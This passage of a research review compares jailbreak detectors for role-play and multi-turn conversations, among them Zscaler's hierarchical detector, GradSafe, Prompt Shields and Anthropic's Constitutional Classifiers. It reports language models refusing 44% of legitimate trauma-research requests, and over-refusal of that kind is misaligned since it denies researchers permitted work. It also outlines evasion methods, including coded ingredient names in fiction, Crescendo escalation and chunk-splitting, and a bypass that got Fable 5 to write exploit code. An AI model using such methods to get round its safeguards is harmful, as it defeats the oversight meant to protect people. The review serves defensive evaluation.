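The study also doesn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as asking Freddy Krueger how he frightens people, so a character that refused all of them would keep its perfect or near-perfect refusal rates. Even a correct refusal can be questionable. Krueger, for example, tells the user to use claws instead of poison, which is harmless in a horror game but less so if the user really wants to hurt someone, as this user says they do.

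### Judging the form or the content

The argument for judging content is that a character's words are dangerous only if they help someone do harm. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a Joker who explains how to make a bomb and then rants about the city's silly rules. A content check could remove the instructions and keep the rant. It would also catch the same instructions in a reply without fiction.

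A prompt's surface features may not show whether it will lead to an unsafe reply. When the same researchers plotted their trained model's hidden states for 500 examples, questions that led to safe and unsafe replies were mixed together in the early layers and formed separate groups only in the deeper ones. They conclude that a risky pairing of villain and question doesn't change the prompt's style or grammar.

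But judging content produces false alarms too. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, often because the survivors' accounts were too graphic, even though the prompts identified the work as research. An automatic scoring system in *Behind the Mask* (2025) gave a gentle story about a village gardener 8 out of 20 for safety awareness and 5 out of 20 for technical safeguards, though such a story has no need for either.

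Checks on replies also miss many jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* includes a test on jailbreaks that had already drawn unsafe replies from ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. AutoDefense, a system that checks only replies, caught 47.3% of them. OpenAI's moderation service let through 56.2% of the prompts, then flagged only 3.1% of the replies to those prompts.

These results support checking early. GuardrailAgent's check on the prompt caught 86.3% of the same jailbreaks before the model had written anything. The prompts also contained the harmful request, so this didn't test detection by form alone. Still, blocking a known persona is quick, and it can happen before the user adds a harmful request. Like Giarrusso and colleagues, Lin and colleagues treat a false alarm as less serious than a missed jailbreak.

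That argument is strongest for subjects where a single answer could do great harm. It is much weaker for everyday chat, where the probe in the earlier calculation would flag about 62 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught. False alarms also affect the same people repeatedly, since a crime novelist may write scenes every day that trigger the detector.

For most subjects, the evidence supports using a prompt's form to decide whether it needs a closer look, and its content to decide whether to refuse it. Suppose PromptGuard 2 flags 48 jailbreaks and 400 harmless prompts, as before, and a slower second check correctly classifies 90% of each. About 43 jailbreaks and 40 harmless prompts would remain flagged, so just over half of the refusals would be correct, up from 11%. The second check wouldn't catch the 50 or so jailbreaks that PromptGuard 2 had missed, so a company would still need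 to check some replies to unflagged prompts.

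## Detection over whole conversations and in deployed services

A user can build a fictional scene over several messages so that no single message contains a complete harmful request. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a play about two burglars, then ask for one burglar to train the other, then complain that the dialogue is vague. The last message might be only "have her correct his mistake". Any harm comes from the messages taken together and from the model's replies to them.

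*SafeDream* (2026) compares several ways of detecting such conversations, including five guard models that check each turn separately. Because these guards don't track how a conversation develops, they can raise an alarm only after harmful content has appeared.

One remedy is to give a detector the whole chat as a single text, but this takes a lot of computation. Most language models compare every token with every other token, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. A chat of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so each layer of the model makes about 37.7 million comparisons. Processing the 24 turns separately takes about 1.6 million per layer.

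### A detector that combines turns

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a cheaper design from the security company Zscaler. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model processes each turn separately, with a marker for the speaker. It produces one vector that summarises the turn and another vector for each token.
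2. A second network compares the summaries, using the order of the turns and who wrote them. It can learn patterns such as a user returning to a subject that the assistant has already refused to discuss.
3. The same network compares the summaries with the token vectors, so it can also use particular words. For 24 turns this adds only about 154,000 comparisons per layer.
4. The network combines the turns, giving some more weight than others, and calculates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

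The detector leaves out the assistant's final reply, so it makes its decision from everything up to the user's latest message.

Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, of which 48,339 were jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if manipulation led the assistant to write something harmful in any turn. Just over half of the jailbreaks, 24,392, belong to a category called "framing and disguise", which includes fictional scenarios, academic pretexts and personas. But the example of a persona is a user who claims to be a journalist, which isn't role-play as defined here because the model doesn't play anyone. Most of the other jailbreaks become more harmful from turn to turn, or repeat a refused request in different words.

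The harmless half combines real and machine-written chats with hard negatives, which are innocent conversations structured like attacks, with features such as increasingly complex questions, polite follow-ups or great length. They serve the same purpose as WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes. Hu and colleagues don't list fiction or role-play among them, so the detector may have had few examples of an innocent scene developed over many turns.

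The test set has 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations. The table compares the detector with three Claude models acting as judges, a Llama model that received only the last four turns, and a simpler version of the detector that averages all turns equally.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Turns averaged equally | 75.6% | 4.6% |
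| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with the simpler version is the most informative because both use the same model to process each turn. Learning how turns relate raised the detection rate by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false positives. Without the token vectors, the detector still caught 90.8% of the jailbreaks, but its false positive rate rose to 5.1%. The researchers suggest this version misclassified some ordinary instructional chats as escalating attacks.

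Hu and colleagues don't report detection rates by strategy, so there is no figure for role-play, but their overall rate gives a rough lower limit for one source. The test set includes 1,003 conversations from XGuard, a collection of attacks that use personas and role-play. The detector missed about 463 jailbreaks in total. Even if all of them came from XGuard, it caught about 54% of the XGuard conversations, so the true rate for that source could be anywhere between 54% and 100%.

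The test also resembles the training data. Language models wrote about 55% of the test jailbreaks, using several of the same strategies as in training, and four of the main sources of harmless chats appear in both sets. The researchers removed any test conversation that shared its first or last user message with a training conversation, which prevents direct copying but can't catch the same scenario in different words.

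The detector can also miss parts of a staged conversation because of its length limits. It uses at most 256 tokens of each message, while the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens. If someone pastes a long scene into one message, the detector could lose more than half of it, possibly including the request. It also keeps only the 24 most recent turns, so in a very long role-play it loses the messages that introduced the characters.

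### When more context makes detection worse

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (September 2026), Sheta and Masoudi adapted GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts, and found that adding earlier messages can make a jailbreak harder to detect.

GradSafe pairs a prompt with "Sure", the start of a compliant answer, and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's parameters (the values it learned in training) would have to change to make that answer more likely. For a small group of parameters, harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts to get a reference direction, then scores a new prompt by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and that reference.

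To apply the detector to a chat, the researchers scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups, or all together. A conversation's score was its highest group score, so one suspicious group was enough to flag it. The detector never received the assistant's replies.

They first tested groups of three messages on 537 jailbreaks written by people and 183 harmless chats written by a language model. The AUC was 0.98, but it fell to 0.76 when they replaced the harmless chats with 2,000 real ones from WildChat. The threshold that had worked best on the artificial chats flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak templates or role-play that tested the model's limits, so a few of the alarms were probably correct, but such chats are unlikely to be common enough to explain the 90.9% rate.

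The next table gives AUC against the real chats. Crescendo is an automated attack in which one model gradually leads another towards a harmful answer. Its results cover 149 successful conversations.

| User messages scored together | Human-written jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
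| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

With Llama, scoring each message alone worked best against human-written jailbreaks, even in long conversations, but it still caught only 51% of the jailbreaks at a 10% false positive rate. Sheta and Masoudi think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because scoring all the messages together worked best with Qwen, though no setting there was much better than guessing.

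The detector did worse than guessing on the Crescendo conversations. Its AUC of 0.305 means that a successful jailbreak usually scored lower than an ordinary chat. The researchers found that the user in these conversations typically began with an informational, historical, fictional or policy question and rarely stated the harmful request directly. The dangerous material appeared mostly in the assistant's replies, which the detector didn't use.

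The two studies use context differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues trained a network on whole conversations, including most of the assistant's replies, so it could learn which turns mattered. Sheta and Masoudi joined the user's messages into one text and compared it with a direction calculated from single prompts. Their result is therefore evidence against simply adding more text, but it doesn't show that context is useless. The result also raises doubt about the 2.8% false positive rate of the Zscaler detector, which was trained on WildChat and other sources that were also used in its test. The rate could be considerably higher on chats from an unfamiliar service.

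### What Prompt Shields covers and returns

Businesses that run chatbots can use a commercial detector instead of building their own. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, checks a user's prompt and any attached documents before the model answers. It is part of a larger service that Microsoft now calls Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to an update to Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025).

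The documentation lists four classes of attack by users. Two are attempts to change the system's rules and the use of codes or ciphers. The other two involve staging:

- "Role-Play" covers prompts that tell the assistant to become a persona without its usual limits. It also covers prompts that treat the assistant as having human emotions, thoughts or opinions.
- "Embedding a conversation mockup" covers invented turns inside a single message that are meant to make the assistant disregard its rules.

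Neither description clearly fits a scene between two smugglers. The smugglers don't replace the assistant's persona, and their dialogue isn't presented as an earlier part of the chat. Prompt Shields might still flag such a scene, since a classifier can catch prompts outside its documented classes, but those classes give no reason to expect it.

The service returns less detail than its list of classes suggests. In Microsoft's example result, the jailbreak entry has two true-or-false values, for whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked the prompt, but doesn't name a class. According to documentation from TrueFoundry, whose software connects companies to the service, Prompt Shields also returns no severity score. A customer therefore can't see whether the filter classed a flagged story as role-play or as a mockup, or how close the story came to passing. With only yes-or-no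 answers, researchers can't calculate an AUC and can measure only the balance of catches and false alarms that Microsoft has chosen.

TrueFoundry's software also splits prompts that exceed the service's length limit, checks each piece separately, and blocks the whole prompt if any piece is flagged. The pieces don't overlap, so a long staged conversation could have its characters in one piece and its request in another.

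Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and advises customers to add other checks. It trained and tested the service in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Microsoft suggests several uses for the service, including on a creative writing platform, where it would block prompts likely to produce offensive content and suggest changes. But the documentation gives no detection or false positive rate, overall or for any class, so a company running such a platform can't use it to estimate how often the service would block harmless stories.

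### Outside tests of commercial detectors

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), a study mainly about evading detectors, includes an outside measurement of Prompt Shields. Before any prompts were altered, the service caught 89.74% of the jailbreaks in the study's dataset and 58.92% of the prompt injections. Meta's Prompt Guard caught all of the same jailbreaks. This baseline test included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate for either detector. The 89.74% figure covers jailbreaks of all kinds and does not reflect any later changes to the service.

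Waibl and colleagues didn't test Prompt Shields, but their results for Lakera Guard, another commercial service, show how misleading a detection rate can be without a false-positive rate. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks on average, more than any other system they tested, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 99.0% of the jailbreaks and 96.2% of the harmless lookalikes, so it hardly distinguished between them. Lakera Guard looks for attempts to manipulate a model, and a harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper could reasonably count as one. False alarms would still be a serious problem for a service with many users who write fiction.

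Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of several commercial platforms. Role-play was among the tactics that got past filters on prompts, and filters on replies sometimes missed the harmful answers that followed. Harmless requests to review code were among the most common false alarms.

A provider may find it difficult to measure its own detector on real traffic because privacy rules and contracts can prevent staff from reading customers' prompts, as Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) explain in *CorrectGuard*. They warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance in real use, and their tests of three open guard models illustrate this. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, missed an average of 46% of the prompts it should have flagged across 13 datasets. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the same guard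 on a strict setting caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests. The 13 datasets also included jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which may explain much of the difference.

Faulkner and colleagues tried using a second model to estimate whether each of a guard's decisions was right. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 84.0% of the decisions by IBM's Granite Guardian, compared with 58.2% for assuming that the guard was always right. The improvement was smaller for the two better guards and varied greatly between datasets, so the method is a promising way to find failures but not yet a reliable way to measure them. The researchers didn't apply it to Prompt Shields.

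### Classifiers trained from written rules about content

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a method that depends less on recognising a jailbreak's form. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules that define harmful and acceptable kinds of content. Language models then use the rules to generate large numbers of training examples for the classifiers. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

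The rules concern subject matter, such as chemical weapons, unlike the pattern rules described earlier, which concern personas or speaker labels. The first version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the model wrote it.

Checking prompts and replies separately left a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited it. In one, the user scattered parts of a request through harmless text. In the other, the user told the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals the names of food flavourings. Fiction makes the second attack easy, since two characters might discuss a recipe after the prompt has explained what each ingredient stands for. Their dialogue looks harmless to a classifier that receives only the reply.

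The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then, as the model writes its reply, checks the reply together with the prompt. To catch the coded recipe, the classifier has to connect the names in the dialogue with their meanings in the prompt. It judges content instead of form, so it doesn't need to have trained on a scene with two cooks. This is a good reason to expect it to cover unfamiliar fiction better, though Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for role-play.

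Checking every exchange with a large classifier is expensive, so the final system has two stages. A probe reads the main model's activations as it writes. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed them. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so a negative classifier score can partly cancel a positive probe score.

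The researchers also had to prevent single words from triggering the probe, so during training they averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one alarming word scores 8 and the 15 tokens around it each score −2, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which counts as harmless. A character can mention a poison without triggering the probe, but a long passage about making it should keep the average high.

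### What testing of the new system found

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. The testers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, judged against a list of criteria.

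| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

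In about 1,736 hours of testing, no one found an attack on the final version that worked on all eight questions. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, mainly because the probe sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The evidence on compute is stronger than the evidence on robustness, because testers found so few successful attacks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If attacks turned up independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

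The refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's original system had refused 0.38%, but the older design in the table refused 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% doesn't come from the new architecture. The rate is also low partly because the rules cover a narrow subject. A system designed to catch every harmful request in fiction would have far more borderline cases.

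Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the paid programme found attacks on the third version in the table that worked for all the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) also reports an automated attack that evades the strongest safeguards in commercial use. Independent comparisons are harder to make because Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers around its own models and doesn't offer them separately, which is why Waibl and colleagues left them out of theirs.

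### Safeguards on newer Claude models

The newer safeguards cover more subjects and seem to interrupt more harmless work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with separate classifiers that look for misuse and jailbreak attempts. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of the main model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. That means fewer than one session in twenty did, compared with one query in 2,000 for the system tested the previous winter, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries.

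Users could easily find false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?", the older model responded instead. The same question later received a normal answer.

Researchers at Amazon found a more serious problem, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government then restricted the model for two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is Anthropic's own and covers one technique the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar attacks the classifier would stop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable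 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards still trigger more often than those of another Claude model, Opus 5. The company kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking, and says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Users can partly check the claim about false positives, because they see when a harmless request gets blocked, but they have no comparable way to count the jailbreaks that the classifiers miss.
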